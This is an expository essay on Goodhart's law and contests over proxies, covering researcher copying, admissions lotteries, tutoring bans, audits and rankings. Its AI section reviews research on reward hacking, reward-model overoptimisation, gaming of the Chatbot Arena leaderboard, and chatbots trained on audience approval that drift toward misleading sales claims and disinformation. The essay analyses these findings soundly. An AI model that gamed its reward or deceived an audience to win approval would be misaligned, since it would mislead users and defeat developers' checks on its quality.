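In these models, methods spread because successful people have successors. Methods can also spread because people copy those ranked above them. Livan (2019), in *Don't follow the leader*, simulated 200 agents who each choose among 1,000 possible actions over 500 rounds. An agent's payoff is the action's potential multiplied by her ability at it. For example, a researcher with an ability of 0.3 in a fashionable field with a potential of 0.9 gets 0.27. In a less fashionable field with a potential of 0.6, where her ability is 0.9, she would get 0.54.

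Livan's model ranks agents by their total payoff so far. The lower an agent's latest payoff, the more likely she is to switch actions. When she switches, she either copies a randomly chosen agent who ranks above her or tries an action at random. Livan varied how often agents copied.

Copying spread actions with high potential, so the total payoff rose with more copying until agents copied about nine times in ten. But most of the gain went to agents near the top, and with a lot of copying the bottom tenth ended up with less than before. Heavy copying also made rank a poorer guide to ability, whether Livan measured ability by an agent's average payoff over all actions or by her best action. The leaders were often agents who had happened to find a good action early. Everyone else copied an action that suited the leaders better than it suited them, and the ranking hardly changed after that.

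The scores in this model accurately record what each agent earned. The ranking fails only as a guide to ability, so someone who cares about total output might accept the result. Livan's agents also have no memory. A real researcher who did badly in a fashionable field could go back to the one that suited her, so copying would probably harm her less. The model's payoffs also don't fall when many agents choose the same action. If they did, copying would be less attractive.

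A 2006 experiment supports the part of the argument about early luck. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts created an artificial cultural market and found that the same items could be much more or less successful when people saw what others had chosen. There is less evidence that copying weakens the link between ability and rank. Livan notes that critics blame rankings for making universities more alike, but this could happen without the wrong universities ranking highest. He suggests a more direct test with citation data, comparing researchers who move into mainstream fields with those who follow their own interests.

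## The parallel in optimised AI systems

In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, standards fell without anyone trying to cheat, because new laboratories copied successful ones. Developers train AI systems in a similar way, by repeatedly adjusting a system towards whatever has scored well. A system in training usually has no rival, but its developer may be competing with others for a place on a leaderboard, and the finished system may compete for customers or readers.

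A common way to train a chatbot is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A second program, the *reward model*, learns from these choices to score any answer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot so its answers score higher. Helpful answers are the purpose, and the reward model's score is the proxy.

A system is *reward hacking* when it gets a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a system from 2016 that scored well in a racing video game without completing the course. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robotic hand that was trained to grasp a ball but only appeared to grasp it. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, so both systems could learn this behaviour without any understanding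 of what their designers wanted.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link with the purpose. In one of these, *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for luck, as it did with the top scorer of 100 candidates. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable because no proxy is exact.

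In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its usual relationship with the purpose no longer holds. Students who spend more hours in the library generally learn more, but Mastroianni spent many of his late hours there on Facebook. This can happen because people oversimplified a relationship they had observed only over a narrow range, or because the relationship itself changes, as when a gauge reads too low because the wind is too strong for it.

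*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link. For example, skill at taking tests is one reason pupils who do well on one test also do well on another. If a teacher trains the whole class in it, the remaining differences between pupils have other causes, and each test becomes a worse guide to the other. Similarly, a planner who builds many windmills where the wind has been strong may slow the wind.

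*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with different aims, such as Hanoi's rat farmers. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on them. An adversary doesn't need a bounty. For example, a recruiter who wants his friends to get jobs, and knows that an employer hires whoever interviews best, can fill the shortlist with friends who interview better than they work. His friends may interview no better than the other applicants overall, but the employer will keep hiring them.

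The variants often occur together, and the same act can fall under different variants depending on who uses the measure. Altering grades is causal Goodhart if the teacher who alters them also uses them herself, and adversarial Goodhart if a school board uses them to judge her.

### True reward rises and then falls

Researchers had often seen chatbots get worse after too much optimisation on a reward model, but few had measured the decline, because that takes a very large number of human judgments. Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion *parameters* (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on these labels, and optimised a language model on the smaller models' scores. They could then check at each stage whether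 the gold score was still rising.

Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model produces *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the developer changes the model itself. They measured how far each method moves from the original model using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero if the original and optimised versions assign the same probabilities to answers and grows as those probabilities move apart. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

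With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward *R*, measured from its starting level, closely followed these curves:

Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The coefficient α represents the early gain and β the loss that eventually overtakes it. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for instance, true reward under best-of-*n* peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. By *d* = 5 the gain has disappeared, although the proxy score has kept rising. Under reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks.

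Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward reached a higher peak. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

Regressional Goodhart can't explain the fall. If errors follow a bell curve and are independent of quality, expected quality always rises with the score, in the proportion λ from the earlier selection formula. Gao and colleagues therefore think extremal Goodhart is mainly responsible. For example, longer answers may be better among those people compared, so a reward model scores length highly, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anyone would want. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial Goodhart, because their models were not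 capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

The experiment may understate the problem. The gold model and the proxies had the same architecture, so they could share mistakes that a person would notice. The experiment also leaves out any gap between the answers people choose and what they want. For example, people who want a robotic hand to grasp a ball might choose one that only appears to grasp it.

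*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality. The formula from earlier work on reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

The effect of the chatbot's size is less clear. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and found that true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both. The review in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one when researchers trained both directly on comparisons. But it also cites work in which more capable agents often exploited badly specified rewards, so developers can't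 rely on larger systems to behave better.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A developer has *M* comparisons and lets the chatbot move a KL divergence of at most *K* from the original. A fraction *p* of all possible answers is relevant to any given question. The average gain in true reward can then be no more than

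σ√(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(1 + 2*pM*))

The formula comes from the same arithmetic as the earlier table of winners among 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates. The highest of *n* draws from a bell curve is roughly √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above the average. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, so the data can't be used to identify anything better than the best relevant answer among those.

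More data helps, but slowly. If every answer were relevant to every question, 1,000 comparisons would limit the gain to 3.9 standard deviations and a million to 5.4. The limit on optimisation should grow with the logarithm of the data, so a developer who collects ten times as many comparisons can allow about 2.3 more units of KL divergence before risking over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward each proxy reached grew roughly with the square root of log *M*. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in *M*. A curve in log *M* without the square root explained 99.0 per cent, so the results support slow growth much more strongly than they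 support the exact formula. The researchers used no human judgments and selected among ready-made answers instead of training a chatbot.

### Rare answers with enormous errors

To keep a chatbot close to the original model, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that whether this works can depend on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. If errors are *light-tailed*, as in a bell curve, and unrelated to quality, relaxing the penalty lets true quality rise without limit. If errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large ones are rare but more common than under a bell curve, a chatbot can earn an arbitrarily high score while its answers are no better than before.

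For example, suppose the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*². An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a million answers. If training raises that to one answer in 100, the average score rises by at least about 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.08. If errors above 100,000 instead occurred once in 10,000 answers, the score would rise by at least as much, with a divergence of about 0.001. A penalty on divergence therefore does little to discourage such errors. If errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, producing errors above 1,000 in one answer out of 100 would require a divergence of about 5,000.

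Kwa and colleagues checked whether the scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, were heavy-tailed. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. The researchers also searched for text that the larger model overrated. A chatbot that gave the best example they found as one answer in 100 would have gained only 0.03 in reward, at a divergence of 13.

Kwa and colleagues prove that these bad solutions exist, not that training will find them. But light-tailed scores don't guarantee light-tailed errors, and real errors probably depend on quality, whereas the favourable result assumes they don't. They recommend a bounded or light-tailed reward. This would stop one extremely overrated answer from dominating the average, but a system can still game a bounded reward, such as a pass-or-fail test.

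### Slowing over-optimisation

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It did not measurably improve the true reward at any given distance from the original model. To know when to stop, a developer needs another way to check quality, such as having people judge a sample of answers. Neth's advice to stop pursuing a measure once things get worse also requires such a check.

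A developer can also collect new comparisons during training and build a new reward model from them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement learning formula. If *k* rounds each cover an equal share of the distance *d*, each round adds (*d*/*k*)(α − β log(*d*/*k*)), and together they give

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*)

With α = 1, β = 0.2 and *d* = 5, one round gives 3.4, two give 4.1 and four give 4.8, so each further round adds less than the one before. This calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same between rounds, which Gao and colleagues did not test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings diminishing gains.

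Correcting one known fault may not be enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested a penalty for length, since optimised chatbots tend to write too much. The penalty changed the results but did not stop over-optimisation, and it may have made it worse. Aouad and colleagues cite research that found that combining several reward models can reduce the problem but doesn't eliminate it. They also cite a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that, apart from trivial cases, a proxy is safe from hacking only if it ranks all possible behaviours in the same order as the true reward, so a developer who had such a proxy would already know the right order.

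### What changes when there is no rival

Selection on an imperfect score works in much the same way for a chatbot's answers as for job candidates. But a single system doesn't have the wasted effort of a tournament, where two candidates can both work harder and end up with the same odds. Training uses expensive computing power, but when a developer keeps the best of 1,000 answers, no competitor loses out or has to spend more to keep up. The supply of high scores isn't fixed either, since all of a chatbot's answers can improve at once. Over-optimisation therefore harms the system's users rather than a competitor who has dropped a place.

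The developer also controls the objective, and can stop training, replace the reward model or abandon a goal that has gone wrong, whereas an admissions officer can't decide how much a university place is worth to an applicant. Training one system on a reward model therefore resembles Hanoi's bounty on rat tails more than a tournament.

A developer with competitors is less free to stop optimising for a leaderboard. If doing so raises her chatbot's rank, she may lose customers by stopping. Rank is then scarce again, and her rivals have to respond.

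### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard created in 2023, became the best-known ranking of chatbots. Visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Each model's score depends on its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited the leaderboard using data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models.

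"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that a few companies could test several unreleased models privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private variants there in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none.

To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way, so luck can easily explain the gap. If that margin is a 95 per cent interval, the top scorer among 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points above its true level. Real differences between variants increase the advantage. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

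Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage, but their figures are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The Arena's operators publicly disputed the simulation. In the operators' favour, choosing the version users like best is ordinary product testing, and it can find a version that really is better. Any part of a score that came from luck should also fade as more people vote after the release. The practice distorts the ranking mainly because some developers could make many attempts while others did not know they could. If every developer had the same number of attempts, scores would still rise, but the order would probably change less.

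Private testing also gives a company more of the prompts that visitors submit. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9 per cent of the prompts with one variant and 19.4 per cent with three. They estimate that Google had received 19.2 per cent of all the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had received 29.7 per cent combined.

This data is valuable to developers. When Singh and colleagues raised its share of a model's training material from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The added data brought limited benefits on other tasks. This comparison, which works like an audit test in schools, suggests that much of the gain was specific to the Arena.

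Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the Arena and had asked the organisers why those models appeared so rarely. Their choice of problems may reflect that experience, though they relied largely on records that others can check. They recommend that the Arena publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit each company to about three private variants at a time. If the variants were identical, that limit would cut the average gain due to luck from about 20 points to 9.

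Keeping test questions secret is another common defence. The Arena gets new questions every day, so a developer can't simply train a model on the answers. But developers who see many of the questions can still train for the typical ones, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects that are popular on the Arena. A hidden test is likely to work better if developers get few attempts and never see the questions.

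### Chatbots trained to win an audience

A company can also train a chatbot directly on what makes people buy, vote or click. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small language models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies, who compared two messages at a time, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou trained Qwen and Llama on the winning messages and, in one version, also trained them to predict the comments.

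After this second kind of training, the models won between 50.5 and 57.5 per cent of contests against their untrained versions. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to flag harmful content in messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories. The table shows the percentage of messages flagged before and after training.

| Type of content | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
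|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Posts encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons, despite instructions to the models to stay truthful. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. But El and Zou's most striking percentage increases start from low levels. The 14 per cent rise in Llama's misleading sales claims amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024. The 189 per cent rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts is more substantial, from 17 posts to 49, but Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training.

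The results also depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described its members by age, sex, education and income instead of by biography, misleading sales claims still rose by an average of 18 per cent and populism by 19 per cent. Campaign disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. This shows that the gain in appeal carried over to people, but not that false claims caused it. El and Zou compare the trained models with untrained ones, so training on any set of sales pitches might account for some of the increase in misleading claims.

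El and Zou describe their subject as competition, but the two messages in each training comparison came from the same model. Neither model responded to a rival's tactics, so the experiment mostly shows the effect of optimising one system for an audience's approval. Competition between companies would explain why a developer might do this and find it hard to stop.

When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI's safeguards blocked the election material but placed no comparable restriction on sales or social media. El and Zou suggest checking for harmful content during training and suppressing it, though they acknowledge that such checks can't cover every kind of harm. A check used this way also becomes a proxy that training can exploit.

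### Clickbait and quality

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model direct competition for an audience. Creators choose how much to invest in quality and how much clickbait to use, and a platform recommends whatever will get the most engagement from each user. Both raise engagement, and clickbait takes less effort, but users dislike clickbait and will leave if the content isn't worth their time. Creators who use more clickbait therefore need more quality to keep their audience. Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality and clickbait rise together and find the same correlation in Twitter data.

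Making clickbait more expensive can therefore lower quality. Suppose a unit of clickbait and a unit of quality add the same engagement, but users leave unless there is at least one unit of quality for each unit of clickbait. Quality costs 1 per unit, and a creator is willing to spend 1 in total. If clickbait is free, she gets the most engagement from one unit of each. If clickbait costs 0.5 per unit, she can afford only 0.67 units of each, so quality falls along with clickbait. This holds as long as clickbait is cheaper than quality; if it becomes more expensive, she does best to spend everything on quality.

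Recommending content by engagement can even be worse for users than recommending it at random. If content made with no effort has some value to users, random recommendations at least deliver that value. When creators compete for engagement, they can keep adding clickbait until the content is barely worth a user's time. Immorlica and colleagues also find that a platform can get more engagement by ranking content by quality, because creators then make better content, but this requires the platform to measure quality.

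The model assumes that users can judge content before they consume it, so creators have to compensate them for clickbait. El and Zou's simulated customers could not check whether the watch case was silicone, so the false claim could win them over without the product being any better. Real customers can read reviews or return the case, which gives sellers more reason to be honest, but only if enough customers find out that the claim is false.

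## What limits the distortion

Customers who discover that a watch case isn't silicone can stop buying from the seller, so the seller soon earns less from the false claim. In many contests, nobody discovers the deception or nobody can act on it. The organizer can still reduce gaming and sabotage by making the prize *W* smaller, but this also reduces useful work.

### Broad tiers instead of exact ranks

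An admissions system can make small differences in rank matter less by sorting applicants into tiers and treating everyone in a tier alike. According to Liu and colleagues, the economists Wojciech Olszewski and Ron Siegel showed in 2019 that this can make students better off, even those who can then expect a worse college, because they don't have to compete as hard.

Suppose the value of colleges runs evenly from 0 to 100, with one seat for each student. Ability is spread just as evenly, and a student with half the ability of another needs twice as much effort for each point of score. Under strict ranking, the best student gets the college worth 100, but the effort of staying ahead of the students behind her offsets 50 of that value. With two tiers, the top half of scorers draw lots for the better half of the seats, and the rest draw lots for the others. The table shows the college value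 each student can expect, minus the burden of effort.

| Student's ability | Strict ranking | Two tiers | Lottery for every seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 12.5 | 25 | 50 |
| 75th percentile | 37.5 | 41.7 | 50 |
| Best student | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With two tiers, the best student expects a college worth 75 instead of 100, but her burden falls by 25. No student loses from either change. The example assumes that preparing for the test teaches nothing and that a good college is worth the same to everyone. If able students gain more from the best colleges, mixing students wastes some of that benefit.

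Strict ranking can still be better for the group when a few people are far more able than the rest, as in Xiao's comparison of rankings and lotteries. But tiers can also motivate people to work. Xiao proves that a single tier with a well-chosen entry requirement produces at least half as much effort as the best possible design.

In *Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions*, Krishna, Lychagin, Olszewski and colleagues (2022) used Turkish admissions data to estimate a model of competition for college places. They calculated that putting a large share of the lowest scorers into one tier would leave no student worse off. They did not try the policy in practice, but a laboratory experiment based on the same estimates broadly supported the result.

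### Drawing lots among the best applicants

Any boundary between tiers concentrates the pressure on people near it, as the pass marks did in Chicago. A lottery makes the boundary matter less. Suppose the university with 150 places for 1,000 applicants stops admitting the top 150 and draws lots among the top 300. Liu and colleagues use an illustration in which skill is spread evenly and luck plays no part in the scores. Under strict ranking, applicants put in effort equivalent to the value of 109 places. The lottery reduces this to 77, even though twice as many people now make an effort and half of them don't get a place.

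This relief comes with a loss for the university, whose average entrant drops from about the 92nd percentile of skill to the 85th. Entrants' scores fall by 31 per cent, partly because they are less skilled and partly because applicants put in less effort for half a chance of a place than for a certain one. Liu and colleagues prove that when a school gives everyone above a single cut-off the same chance of a place and rejects the rest, the school does best with no randomness, while applicants as a group do best with a pure lottery. They count all effort as useful to the school, so the school would lose less from randomness if part of the score came from gaming.

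The lottery also narrows the gap between groups. If half the applicants have an environment that raises their scores by 10 per cent, strict ranking gives them 95 of the 150 places. The lottery gives them 83, and a draw among all 1,000 applicants would give them 75. The lottery also reduces the extra effort that disadvantaged applicants need to clear the bar.

A school can sometimes gain by making admission partly random. If a few applicants are far more skilled than the rest, they can clear a strict cut-off with little effort. Liu and colleagues show that the school may then do better by giving the top-ranked applicants a high chance of admission and the next group a lower one, so that the most skilled have a reason to compete for the top ranks.

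Dutch medical schools ran a similar system for years. They guaranteed a place to applicants with an average school mark of at least 8 out of 10 and held a lottery for the others, with better odds for higher marks. The guarantee followed a public outcry in the 1990s over a pupil with outstanding marks who had repeatedly lost the draw. The Netherlands abolished the lottery in 2017 but has since allowed universities to bring it back. People seem to resent losing a lottery more than missing a place by one point, even though missing by one point may be just as much a matter of luck.

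### Bans and curfews on tutoring

A government can restrict what competitors do to win a prize without changing the prize itself. In July 2021 China barred companies from tutoring children for profit in school subjects during the nine years of compulsory education. It also banned classes in these subjects at weekends and in school holidays. According to the Ministry of Education, the number of tutoring centres for these subjects had fallen from about 124,000 to under 10,000 by February 2022.

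That figure counts only licensed centres, so it can fall while children continue lessons elsewhere. Within weeks of the ban, the ministry warned against tutors working under cover as housekeepers or live-in nannies. In 2023 it introduced fines for unlicensed tutoring. Families still had reasons to want a tutor because the entrance exams for senior high school and university remained.

South Korea's military government banned nearly all private tutoring in 1980, but illegal lessons continued, and the Constitutional Court struck down what remained of the ban in 2000. The later curfews on hagwons were milder. *Regulating Private Tutoring Consumption in Korea* (Choi and Choi, 2016) found that a 10 p.m. curfew did not significantly reduce the time or money families spent on tutoring overall. High-school students switched to other forms. The paper warned that this could make opportunities less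 equal, because richer families buy more tutoring.

Their result seems to conflict with that of Kim and colleagues, who found that curfews cut spending by richer families. Only a minority of pupils were in a hagwon late at night, so an average over all pupils could hide a real change in that minority. The two studies also used different comparisons, and neither is conclusive.

Evading a ban on tutoring affects the ranking as well as the amount of effort. If tutoring adds 50 points to a child's score and a ban stops nine in ten families from using it, each child who is still tutored gains 50 points on those who are not. A ban that some families evade can therefore save most families money and still make the exam a worse guide to ability. It mainly helps families who would gladly stop tutoring if others did, because fewer of their rivals now have tutors.

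### Taxing the race

A tax discourages effort without forbidding it. Without a tax, Ann and Ben each choose an effort of *Wh*, and a tax of *t* on each unit lowers that to *Wh* − *t*. With *Wh* = 1 and *v* = 0.4, a tax of 0.6 gives the efficient effort of 0.4, and the firm can return the revenue to them. To set the right tax, though, the firm has to know *v* and observe effort.

Governments can observe spending more easily. Robert Frank has long proposed replacing the income tax with a *progressive consumption tax*. Each household would report its income, subtract what it saved and a large allowance, and pay tax on the rest at rates that rise steeply with spending. If the top rate were 100 per cent, a rich family planning a $200,000 extension would need $400,000 to build it. Frank expects such families to build less. Their neighbours would too, so nobody would lose standing, and the money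 could go into investment or public services.

This argument is strongest for spending that mainly impresses other people, but the tax falls on all spending above the allowance. A family that pays for a nurse is taxed the same way as one that buys a bigger car. Taxing only positional goods would avoid this, but the surveys that identify such goods are a weak basis for a tax code, and people could shift to competing through whatever was exempt. They could also compete over wealth, which a tax on spending encourages them to accumulate. Supporters can answer that an inheritance tax would limit that.

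Retired people would have a different complaint, because they would pay tax on spending from savings that had already been taxed as income. Administering the tax may be an even harder problem. India and Ceylon introduced personal expenditure taxes in the late 1950s, on the advice of the economist Nicholas Kaldor, and dropped them within a decade after they raised little money. Tax offices now have better records, so those failures don't prove that Frank's version would fail.

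Education is a difficult case for any such tax because some of the spending is productive. In Kim and colleagues' model, a tax on education spending also reduced long-run output.

### Adding measures to the score

The organiser can also change the measure. Suppose the firm averages sales with a second measure, such as customer ratings. Useful work raises both equally, but Ann has to game each one separately. With *Wh* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, gaming added 0.5 points to her score when only sales counted. Now each unit of gaming on sales raises her score by half as much, so she does half as much of it, and it adds only 0.125 points. If ratings are as hard to game as sales, gaming them adds another 0.125, for a total of 0.25.

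If ratings are four times as easy to game (*k* = 2), the reform increases the gaming in Ann's score. She halves her gaming of sales from 0.5 units to 0.25, but she also games ratings by a full unit, so her score now contains 0.625 points of gaming. An easily gamed measure can still help if its weight is small enough. If the firm gives ratings a weight of only 20 per cent, the total falls to 0.4.

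The firm must also be able to keep to those weights. Frankel and Kartik's bank does best if it commits to responding weakly to a gamed score, but competition may prevent this. Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2025) shows how a separate scoring company can help by combining several features of a borrower into one score and giving the bank only that score. To discourage gaming, the most accurate scoring rule gives some features less weight than their predictive value justifies. It gives others more so that the score is still right on average.

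If the bank could see every feature, it would be tempted to undo the underweighting. Borrowers would have less reason to manipulate the underweighted features, so those features would become more informative and the bank would want to give them more weight. Borrowers would expect that and start gaming them again. Showing the bank only the score removes the temptation, and although the bank loses some information, in Ball's model it still prefers the score. This requires a scoring company that wants to be accurate, which may not be true of a publisher trying to sell copies of its ranking.

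Organisations rarely know how easy a new measure is to game until people have tried. John and colleagues describe a *proxy treadmill*, in which agents find a way around a measure, the regulator changes it or adds another, and agents find a way around that too. Employers who add new criteria because grades have inflated are an example. The treadmill tends to produce more rules and administrators, and people spend more of their time documenting work than doing it.

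Repeatedly revising a measure as competitors learn to game it can still be worthwhile. John and colleagues cite the long contest between drug companies and regulators. Companies got around many rules during the twentieth century, but medicines became far safer than when people bought arsenic as a cure-all.

### Formulas that competitors cannot predict

Some of this gaming depends on knowing the formula. Suppose a teacher can teach basic skills or reasoning, and the exam will cover only one of them. If she knows which, she has a reason to neglect the other. If the examiners choose the subject at random after she has finished teaching, she can protect herself by teaching both.

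Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, analyse incentive schemes that leave workers unsure how much each of two tasks will count. Workers under these schemes divide their effort more evenly but bear more risk for the effort they make. The uncertainty is most likely to be worthwhile when the employer badly needs both tasks done, when workers have only a weak preference between them, and when workers strongly dislike risk. A worker who doesn't mind risk has little reason to hedge and may gamble on one task.

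A fixed secret formula offers less protection than a random draw, because competitors can learn it from past results or from insiders. Secrecy also makes it harder to catch an organiser who changes the formula to favour a friend. In a commentary on John and colleagues, the biologist David Haig describes a trade-off between two kinds of corruption, in which clear criteria give the people being judged more opportunity to cheat and vague criteria give the judges more. Publishing the list of possible questions and drawing from it in public partly avoids both problems.

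### Who pays the auditor

Audits can deter gaming that breaks a rule. If Ann is caught with probability *p* and faces a penalty of *F* for each unit of gaming, she does *k*(*Wh* − *pF*) units and stops once *pF* reaches *Wh*. With *Wh* = 1 and a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the penalty has to be 10 per unit to stop her. Higher stakes require more audits or harsher penalties, and harsher penalties do more damage when the auditor is wrong. Rivals for rank can help by reporting cheats, since they move up if a cheat is disqualified, but they also gain from false accusations.

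An auditor may have a reason not to report violations. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, describes a two-year field experiment that changed this for some plants. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat a sample of their measurements. Auditors under the old system had systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. The changes led to far fewer of these false passes, and the factories cut their pollution.

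The results are unusually strong evidence for a remedy, because plants were assigned to the new rules at random and pollution itself fell. But pollution is easier to check than learning. An auditor can count the students in a Columbia seminar, but a university that really caps its seminars at 19 will pass the audit whether or not students learn more.

### Competition between rankings

A university that depends on one ranking has to follow that ranking's formula. In *Strength in Numbers?*, Sauder and Espeland (2006) compared law schools, where U.S. News dominated, with business schools, which had several prominent rankings. They argued that having several rankings weakened the influence of each, since a school that did badly in one could point to another. Business schools differ from law schools in other ways too, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Several rankings can also mean several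 sets of figures to manage.

Competition between raters does more harm when those being rated choose the rater. Companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own credit ratings. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn studied what happened as Fitch took market share from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Ratings from the two older agencies rose, but they became less closely related to bond yields and worse at predicting defaults.

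An institution that grades strictly on its own can put itself at a disadvantage. In 2004 Princeton set a target of 35 per cent for the share of A grades. John and colleagues report that no other university followed, students began to rate Princeton lower, and the university eventually dropped the target. Employers may have learned more from its grades than before, but its students were competing with graduates who had higher grades.

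### When pressure falls on the regulator

John and colleagues think a proxy will stay closer to its purpose when whoever sets it suffers if the two diverge. Suppose a firm wants profit and judges its sales department by revenue, and the department judges its staff by the number of calls they make. Staff may then cut calls short to fit in more, and lose sales. Revenue and profit fall, and managers have to find a better measure or risk bankruptcy. John and colleagues contrast this with a story, probably invented, about a Soviet nail factory overseen by planners whom customers could not put out of business. When the planners rewarded the number of nails, the factory made millions of useless tiny ones, and when they rewarded weight, it made one gigantic nail.

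Some of the commentaries published with the article test this argument. Milind Watve, an independent researcher in India, argues that universities face little corrective pressure because nobody at the top has a clear view of the purpose. A company's owners can look at its profits, but there is no comparable measure of whether science is advancing. Journals, researchers and funders also gain from one another's gaming, since journals want citations, researchers want papers in highly cited journals, and funders who count both don't have to read the papers. In their reply, John and colleagues accept that such shared interests can entrench a bad proxy, but they take the many complaints about it as a sign that academics still remember its purpose.

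Watve's example fits their theory, since pressure on the regulator is weak and the proxy does badly. The American bank Wells Fargo fits less easily. It faced plenty of competition, yet for years it pressed staff to sell more products to each customer. Staff responded by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees over the practice, and in 2016 regulators fined it $185 million. Market pressure had not stopped the practice, perhaps because the false accounts did the bank little harm until outsiders exposed them.

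Competition also protects a measure's purpose only when competitors must serve that purpose to survive. Haig points out that self-interest is not a reliable proxy for the collective good. A firm that loses money when its salespeople cheat it has good reason to stop them, but it may not have the same reason if they cheat only the customers.

### Professional norms

People who care about the purpose behind a measure need less monitoring. In Braganza's model, this concern alone kept practices from drifting all the way to the proxy. John and colleagues recommend encouraging professional norms, and warn that detailed targets can weaken them by making doctors or scientists feel that nobody trusts them to do good work. They also mention an experiment, described by one of their commentators, in which people gamed instructions that seemed arbitrary but stopped when the instructions were clear and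 the procedure was fair.

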